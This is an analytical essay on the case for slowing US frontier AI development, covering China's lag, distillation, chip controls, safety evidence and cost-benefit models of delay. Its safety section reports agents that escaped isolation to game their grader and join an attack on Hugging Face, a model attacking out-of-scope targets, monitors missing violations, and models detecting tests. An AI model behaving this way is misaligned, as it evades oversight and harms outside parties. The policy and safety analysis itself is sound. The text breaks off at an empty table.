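- **Published methods.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Ho thinks copying of this kind helps the follower less than people assume, because American companies read Chinese papers too and a follower must still spend months on its own training run.
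- **Cheaper data.** Frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely, and for much less, months later. ChinaTalk's author says a company that waits can put the savings into something else.
- **Theft.** A spy who steals a finished model gives China that model's abilities at once, but not the means to build the next one. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, China steals both models and research secrets and still trails by three to six months through 2028, because it lacks compute. This is a forecast and not a measurement.
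- **Chips.** Chinese companies smuggle restricted American chips or rent them in data centres abroad.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to close the first channel by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning and trying to detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic says these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a cost of perhaps 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own early figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk notes that hiding the reasoning does little to protect coding skills, because customers must still see the code and the actions the model takes. Chinese companies can run that code and train on whatever works. They can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's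 Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

### From compute to months of lead

ChinaTalk's author estimates how far behind China would be if it could not copy. The calculation rests on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, and runs as follows:

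1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, or half.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch observes.

A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so under IFP's conversion each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The size of the lead this implies depends on which compute is counted. Ho's tenfold gap would give about 11 months, and a sevenfold gap about nine. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put total American compute capacity at just over six times China's (77% against 12%). That would be worth a little under nine months, and copying would then explain only about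 two months of China's closeness instead of 6.5.

The 16-fold figure is probably better because it is more recent and compares the companies that build frontier models. National totals include a lot of computing that isn't used for training. But converting a computing advantage into a lead in time is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage equals one to two years, more than IFP's method implies.

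The half that IFP credits to distillation is the least well-supported number. It relies on a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. The close match with Epoch's seven months doesn't confirm it, since anything else that offset China's chip shortage would leave the same remainder. ChinaTalk rejects one alternative, that Chinese companies might use their chips better, citing Ho's argument that companies with more compute can run more experiments and hire better researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, agrees that the gap could almost double without distillation.

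The ChinaTalk article considers IFP's estimate slightly low because it omits cheaper data, theft and borrowed ideas. The article concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not copy. That figure doesn't seem to include the two months added earlier for unreleased models, which would raise the total to 15 or 16 months.

### A year at half speed

Suppose the United States has a nine-month lead, measured in months of progress at today's pace, and then runs at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. If China continues at full speed, it makes 12 months of progress and the lead shrinks to three months. If China slows by a quarter, it makes nine months of progress and the lead shrinks to six. China might instead just reproduce each American model nine months later.

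| What China does | American lead after one year | When China draws level if both continue |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps full speed | 3 months | After 18 months |
| Slows by a quarter | 6 months | After 36 months |
| Copies each American model nine months late | 4.5 months | Never |

In the last case, China ends the year with the capability the United States had three months into the slowdown. The United States had made only six weeks' worth of progress by then, so its lead in capability halves even though China is still nine months behind on the calendar.

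Opponents of slowing assume the first row. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. A moratorium would also slow the United States more than the example does. If the United States stopped completely for a year and China continued at full speed, China would finish three months ahead. The ChinaTalk article assumes something closer to the other rows, because a slower leader gives its followers less to copy.

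China's steady lag could support either side. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats it as a sign of copying, with each Chinese release following an American one by the months distillation takes. Ho thinks the lag has been steady because the compute gap hasn't changed much. If China is mostly copying, it will slow when the United States does, but if it is mostly held back by compute, it will continue at the pace its chips allow.

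Copying may explain why China is so close behind, but China may be able to advance quickly without it. By IFP's figures, China would be 13 months behind if it could not copy American models, but it would still advance at full speed if its compute kept growing as quickly as before. If the United States slowed to half speed, China would then catch up in 26 months. China's dependence on American models therefore makes a slowdown of a year or so much safer for the American lead, but it can't protect that lead indefinitely. A slowdown may also take time to affect China, because Chinese companies can keep learning from American models already on sale.

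Reports from late 2026 suggest that Chinese AI companies slow down when they lose access to other companies' models or to overseas computing. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation, and the launch could slip into 2027. It did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But the reports rely on anonymous sources, and an American slowdown would not by itself cause Moonshot to lose that computing.

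Better estimates of the US lead might not resolve the political disagreement over slowing down. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that anxiety about China makes any lead seem too small, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to slow down. Anyone who accepts Amodei's condition could answer her by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough.

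### Limits on training and delays in release

The example assumed that the United States slows the development of its models. ChinaTalk argues that limits on American compute or on AI-automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. By IFP's conversion, halving American compute would cut the compute advantage from 16-fold to eightfold and shorten the lead by about three months. A limit that held American compute constant while China's kept growing would reduce the lead more, because the lead would keep shrinking every month.

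The effect of limits on using AI to automate research is harder to estimate. Ho considers the gains from automation noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects them to grow. They would favour the companies with the most compute and the best models, which are currently American. A ban on automated research would therefore give up a growing American advantage, although automated research is also the activity that most worries advocates of pacing.

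If American companies kept developing but held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it. According to ChinaTalk, this would preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it. But Epoch measures the lead in released models, which could at first appear to shrink from seven months to about one. Politicians would probably take this as proof that China was catching up.

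The delay would cost American companies sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would win all of them. Customers could keep using the American models they already have. Because development inside the companies would continue, this policy best protects the American lead but does the least to address fears of losing control of AI.

### What chip controls have done

If compute determines how fast China can go on its own, chip controls affect how long the United States can slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says China remains close because of its talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. Kyle Chan, who is more critical of the race, agrees in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that the controls slow Chinese companies for now. Neither account isolates the effect of the controls, and the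 United States would probably have more compute even without them, since its companies spend far more on data centres.

Enforcement has been uneven. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries until November, when the department began to require licences for data centres that supply them with large amounts of computing. Days later it placed trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

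Critics argue that the controls will backfire because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Chan accepts this as a medium- to long-term effect. DeepSeek is already moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and analysts cited by Lin think Huawei's systems could partly fill the gap by 2027. Ho doesn't expect China to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about the years after that. The controls would therefore help a slowdown that began soon more than one that began in the 2030s.

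Cutting off distillation could backfire in a similar way. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly wanted to avoid trouble with Washington, but he also argued that copying can help a company catch up but rarely lets it overtake, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. If they are right, American companies that block copying may force Chinese companies to learn the skills they need to lead. But Chinese researchers already have good reasons to attempt original work, and they would have to do it with fewer chips.

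### Whether China is racing towards the same goal

China's stated policy is mostly about using AI. According to Brookings, its 2017 development plan and newer "AI Plus" programme aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. Chan says Chinese leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously but aren't organising their policy around reaching AGI. JPMorganChase likewise sees the United States betting on the most capable models and China on cheap, good-enough ones that spread widely.

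Other evidence suggests a more direct contest. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to Just Security. This doesn't contradict Chan, since influence could come from selling cheap models around the world. But Ho sees signs of a stronger push for AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan. Companies may also have different goals from the state. Liang came to see AGI as a good bet because of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek has worked on language models since.

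China could overtake a slower United States without racing for AGI, just by continuing to improve its models. Its aims matter more to whether it would speed up once it saw an opening. Chinese companies would need far more compute to do so, so a sudden acceleration is unlikely while the chip controls hold. If they did get ahead and kept publishing their models, American companies could copy them in turn. Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a speech in July 2026, though ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asks whether the commitment will last.

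China's state media have treated the American slowdown debate as a trick. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who say that both American camps want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicts that no company will really slow down and says that each wants the others to. Amodei made the containment charge easier to argue by pairing his call for pacing with demands for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. State media reflect what Beijing wants people to hear, so they are poor evidence of what it would do if American companies slowed.

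Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she says only a major security incident might change its mind about releasing models openly. The government has held its companies back before. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that companies delayed new models by three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. Most of the testing required since then checks for political and social content, but Sheehan thinks Beijing could use the same system against models that are dangerously good at hacking.

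## The safety case for slowing down

A slowdown that made AI much safer could be worthwhile even if the United States lost part of its lead. The argument that slowing down would make AI much safer rests on three claims. The first is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The second is that developers and governments would use extra time to reduce the danger. The third is that slowing down would give them that time, rather than delay progress that then arrives all at once.

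Someone could accept that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them and still prefer to spend more on control without slowing development. Slowing down makes sense only if more money and staff can't close that gap quickly enough, and if the extra months are used to close it.

### The warning from Britain's testers

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They believed this but said they "remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially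 more capable systems".

A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work does not show that they will fail. Software companies routinely release products without such evidence and fix them later, but engineers don't open bridges that way. The directors' warning therefore matters more to people who think a serious AI failure would be impossible to repair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham responded by asking for an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, rather than for a slowdown.

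Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, goes further than the directors. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he calls progress in capabilities exponential and progress in controlling AI "linear at best, if not constant".

UK AISI's measurements support the first half of that claim for hacking. In December 2025, the institute found that the length of some hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February, that length was doubling in under five months, or growing more than fivefold a year, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

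The second half of Yampolskiy's claim is too sweeping, because some protections have improved quickly too. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system they tested remained vulnerable, so safeguards can improve this much and still be too weak. These safeguards also mainly stop people from misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model breaking rules without being asked to.

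The institute has struggled to keep its tests hard enough. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. The result therefore doesn't show that a publicly available model could break into a well-defended company. Even so, the result shows that specialists underestimated how fast hacking skills would improve, though they had raised their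 forecasts throughout the year. Developers who plan to stop when a test reveals danger need to predict roughly when that will happen.

### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

The July attack on Hugging Face began with about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to coordinate. They spent five days trying to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the British letter. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the grader worked, not to steal the answers.

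The attack did little damage, and a sceptic could argue that it was an ordinary computer security failure, which calls for better isolation and monitoring at OpenAI rather than a slowdown across the industry. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. He worries that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the attack undermines the assumption that a developer would notice such behaviour in time.

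Newer models can behave worse than older ones. UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that, in simulated hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the test more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The researchers had turned off the filters meant to block this behaviour, so they measured what the model attempted, not what it would achieve in public use.

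Human supervision is also limited. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and people read only about one in 2,000 of the logs that an automated monitor flags, according to ai-monitor. Reading so few could be enough if the monitor reliably ranked the worst cases first, but monitors can miss many violations. When UK AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations. That rose to 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, so giving a monitor more information can make it less accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra also recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, despite efforts to disguise the tests. If a model can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

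### How much AI speeds up AI research

The danger grows if AI speeds up its own development. UK AISI warns in its *Technical primer* that this could outpace work on measuring capabilities and testing protections, though it also gives reasons progress could slow. Problems can arise even without full recursive self-improvement. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss can affect the next generation of models.

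The companies report rapid growth in AI's share of the work:

- **Anthropic.** Claude models led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work already involved AI substantially, according to Inc. Russia (2026).
- **OpenAI.** Each researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours without human help, ai-monitor reports.

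These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast can be right only if AI also speeds up much of the work that people lead.

OpenAI's figure, by contrast, could overstate the speed-up. Six extra days of agent labour for each day a researcher works would make research seven times as fast if an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's and nothing else slowed the work. METR's much lower estimate is for a different company, but it suggests that agents spend a lot of their time on less valuable tasks or waiting for scarce compute.

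Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own assessments. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic has not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model, and UK AISI acknowledges that the loop could slow because compute and fresh training data are scarce and models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results.

Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the speed of research, and the first generation takes 12 months to build. If each further generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take nine months and just under seven, so progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 months and 27, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. The companies' figures describe AI's contribution but give little indication of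 how quickly research is getting harder.

The argument that capabilities are outrunning control doesn't depend on AI progress accelerating forever. If the pace doubles just once, the time available for safety work before any given level of capability is halved, and less of that work gets done unless it speeds up too.

### Whether extra time would make AI safer

Amodei thinks his objection to a pause in 2023 no longer applies. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it to work on alignment.

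Safeguards against misuse have become much stronger from one generation of models to the next, which offers some support for slowing down. But time alone may not have produced the gain, because companies and testers also put in more effort. Harder problems, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test, may not be solved at the same rate.

AI could make the extra time more productive by doing safety research itself. A company that held back its next model could set thousands of copies of its current one to work on alignment, and might then achieve far more in a year than human researchers could alone. This should work best where a program can score the results, as in a search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and worst where researchers disagree about what would count as success. It would also be risky to rely on an agent that games its grader,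 so the same overstretched supervisors would have to check its findings. Slowing down would give them more time to do so.

Governments could also benefit from the extra time. The ITU reports that Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls the gap between fast technology and slow government the "pacing problem". Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But extra time will not help much if governments understaff their AI testing bodies. The American CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

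Companies have reasons to keep any delay short. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to build successors, well below the 60 to 90 days Amodei had proposed. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, links the gap to pressure from investors. At 14 days per model, it would take 26 models for the waits to add up to one year. Anthropic has taken other steps, and Amodei says the wait may grow, but the extra year or two he hopes for would need a much larger slowdown.

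Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei has explained why the time would be enough. On his Substack, thezvi, he says Amodei believes that good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can do so now, or why he would notice in time if it couldn't. The Hugging Face attack lends some support to this objection, since OpenAI did not notice what its own agents were doing.

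Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of building frontier models while showing rivals that safer practices are possible. He accepts that competitors copy some of those practices, but argues that Anthropic's participation also pushes them to build faster and that even its standards are "woefully inadequate". He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and a universal pause would remove that objection. If Amodei would still oppose one, his position depends more on his confidence in safety work than on his worry about rivals.

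### The argument for stopping outright

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a year or two would not be nearly enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't design the goals that an AI system acquires in training, and they can't read those goals off its numbers.
2. Goals that produce good behaviour in training can produce very different behaviour once a system is powerful enough to have options it never had in training.
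3. A superintelligence with goals even slightly foreign to ours would use resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.
4. Developers can learn from failures only while their systems are too weak to win. The first system that could win has to be safe on the first attempt.

If the last step is right, more experiments on today's models will help less than Amodei expects. He compares the models of 2023 to bacteria next to today's, but by the same reasoning, today's may be bacteria next to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt until the science is far more mature.

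Amodei has objected that arguments of this kind rest on the hidden assumption that a superintelligence would pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency. Critics in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* reply that this is a carefully argued conclusion. Today's models have many inconsistent habits, which fits Amodei's view, but the Hugging Face agents stuck to one objective for days and sacrificed themselves for the group, which fits his critics' view better. Neither observation settles how a much more capable system would behave.

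Who is right about experiments depends on how gradually AI improves. If each generation is only a little stronger than the last, developers can test their methods on a system almost as capable as the one they worry about, and most failures will be small enough to survive. If AI research speeds up so much that a system gains years' worth of ability in weeks, developers may learn little about the next system from their last safe experiment. A slower pace makes gradual improvement more likely, so Amodei's case for learning from experience is strongest when developers slow down.

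Supporters of a ban on superintelligence only have to show that the risk is serious and that most of AI's benefits can be kept without it. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article in LabourList, argues for an international ban for the foreseeable future that would leave companies free to build AI tools for medicine, public services and ordinary businesses. It points out that OpenAI says nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it. The argument is weaker if the largest benefits require the same general abilities that make a system dangerous.

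In thezvi's *AI #197*, Mowshowitz gives a reason to stop that would remain even if alignment improved. He argues that people with an obedient superintelligence would still face strong pressure to let it make more and more decisions, because every known alternative would look worse. He calls it "kind of insane" to keep building superintelligence without a plan for avoiding this. On this view, people would need to use the extra time to develop a political plan as well as a technical one.

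### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

Critics of a pause argue that it may not delay dangerous AI at all. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they build up an "overhang" of unused capacity to make better AI, which they can use all at once when the pause ends. Developers then skip the intermediate models they might have learned from, and society has less time to adjust to each advance.

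The size of a pause's effect depends on what it stops. Suppose that each year compute for training grows fourfold and better methods make each unit three times as productive. Effective compute, which counts both, then grows twelvefold a year. If it starts at 1 and AI becomes dangerous at 144, developers would reach that level in two years without a pause. The table shows the effect of a one-year pause in training if companies could use everything they had accumulated as soon as the pause ended.

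| What keeps growing during the pause | Effective compute when training resumes | Delay in reaching 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 12 | None |
| Chips only | 4 | About 5 months |
| Methods only | 3 | About 7 months |
| Neither | 1 | 12 months |

In the first row, developers reach the dangerous level at the same time as they would have without a pause. They have a full year to study the old models, but the first new model after the pause is a twelvefold jump, so researchers get no time with the models in between. Amodei's argument about 2023 suggests that this pause helps less than it seems to, because he thinks researchers can learn much more from stronger models.

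That row probably exaggerates the overhang. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, and investors would be less willing to pay for data centres if they thought a pause might last. Researchers also find better methods largely through experiments on large computers, so a limit on training would slow new ideas. Even with the chips in place, a training run takes months and the first attempt may fail. However, companies could keep buying chips to serve customers with existing models, and use those chips for training later.

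A gradual restart avoids a jump, and so does pacing. At half speed, effective compute in the example grows about 3.5-fold a year and reaches 144 after four years instead of two, with intermediate models along the way. But if chips and methods keep accumulating at the old rate, after two years the companies are using an effective compute of 12 when they could be using 144. If a government then suddenly dropped the limit, or a company secretly broke it, effective compute could jump twelvefold. The overhang is therefore an argument for limiting chips as well as training, and for making a limit hard to drop suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict research into more efficient methods.

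Limiting chips alone could still provide useful time. If training compute stayed constant and methods kept improving threefold a year, developers would reach 144 after about four and a half years, two and a half years later than without a limit. But if AI doubled the pace of that improvement, methods would improve ninefold a year. Developers would then reach 144 in about 17 months with growing compute and about 27 months with constant compute, so the limit would delay them by only ten months. In that case, a slowdown meant to provide Amodei's extra year or two would also have to restrain the use of AI to improve AI.

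## What a delay costs

Even without competition from China or any other rival, there would be a case for moving fast. If advanced AI will cure diseases, raise incomes and lift people out of poverty, each year of delay postpones those benefits, and people who die during that year never receive them.

The lost income matters too. Suppose AI would raise growth in income per person from 2% to 10% a year. A one-year delay would leave incomes about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been, for as long as the faster growth continues. Families who struggle to buy food and medicine would notice that loss, though a family in a rich country might barely notice it.

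This argument assumes that the benefits arrive as soon as the models do. New drugs still need clinical trials, and many people die of illnesses that could be treated if they could get existing medicines. The harm from a delay also depends on the kind of slowdown. A year of research at half speed sets later models back by six months, and laboratories can keep using the models they have. The calculations below assume the worst case, in which a one-year delay postpones everything advanced AI would bring by a full year.

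### How much safety a year must buy

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the figure as 170,000 a day. Suppose that AI would have saved all of them, that only people alive today count, and that every life counts equally. A one-year delay would then lose 0.75% of present lives and extinction would lose all of them, so the delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

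That slightly overstates the cost, because AI would have saved the people who die during the delay only if it had gone well. If the chance of extinction is 20%, the threshold is 0.6 percentage points.

The smaller the risk, the larger the share of it a delay has to remove to be worthwhile. A year's delay has to remove about a thirteenth of the risk if AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and three-quarters if the chance is 1%. The economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, 2025). The safety case above covers whether a delay would lower the risk.

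The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI would avert every death, and only present people count | 0.75 points |
| AI would avert a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| The people who die would have gained a quarter as many years as the average person | 0.19 points |
| Future people together count as much as everyone alive today | 0.38 points |
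| Future people together count 99 times as much | 0.0075 points |

The third row accounts for most people who die being old. If AI only gave them an ordinary lifespan, they might gain ten years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left to lose. But if AI could make old people young again, an 80-year-old would have nearly as much to gain as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.75.

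Counting future people lowers the threshold for justifying a delay, because extinction would prevent their lives, while a delay would only postpone them. Bostrom used this reasoning in 2003 to show that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, object that it would also justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't do. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

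Giving weight to future people also lowers the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay only up to a point. While the world waits for AI, it remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If a safe superintelligence would remove a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from such causes, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points just to keep the total risk of extinction from rising, however much the future counts. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes more generally that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks, and to increase it when the risk from AI is relatively low.

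*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) turns this into a rule of waiting until another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than a year's exposure to other dangers would add. Suppose AI starts with a 20% chance of causing extinction, safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers add 0.1% a year. The wait would then be about 29 years, and the risk from AI at launch would be just under 1%.

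### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that AI could destroy humanity. In his 2026 paper, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and his analysis supports a far shorter wait than Binder's rule does.

His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that everyone dies at launch, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would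 fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building it, so his second model asks how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Put another way, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%. A world that starts at 20% should therefore wait only eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait a little over nine years. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, the waits are 2.6 and 3.9 years, and the risk at launch is about 3%.

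These results change when Bostrom adds more realistic preferences. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If people also value each extra year of life less than the one before, the best delay is 1.1 years.

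Bostrom's model also allows for safety work speeding up once developers have a system capable of AGI to study. In many versions of the model, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles Amodei's view that stronger models teach researchers more. The strategy depends on developers studying the system before it becomes dangerous. If the system could escape or speed up its own development while developers were studying it, part of the risk would come before the pause.

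The short waits depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom gives people a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that leaves them an average of 40 more years of life. But only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, since most of the world's population is fairly young. With that figure in his formula, the risk level at which to launch falls from 19% to 6%, and the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still much longer than eight months.

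Most critics have focused on Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people also want their children to live well and the world to survive. Another argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that this is not his all-things-considered view of ethics, but that it may be part of a more complete view and so is worth studying separately. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour moving quickly until near the end, but he then recommends a pause, which Haggstrom's reading leaves out.

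### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) first models AI's effect on income. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending the world in each year people use it. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, around six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained from growth, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12% and they should stop immediately.

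As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. In the 1% case, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption instead of six. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

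- If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that humanity dies out.
- If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%.

In a second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

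| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
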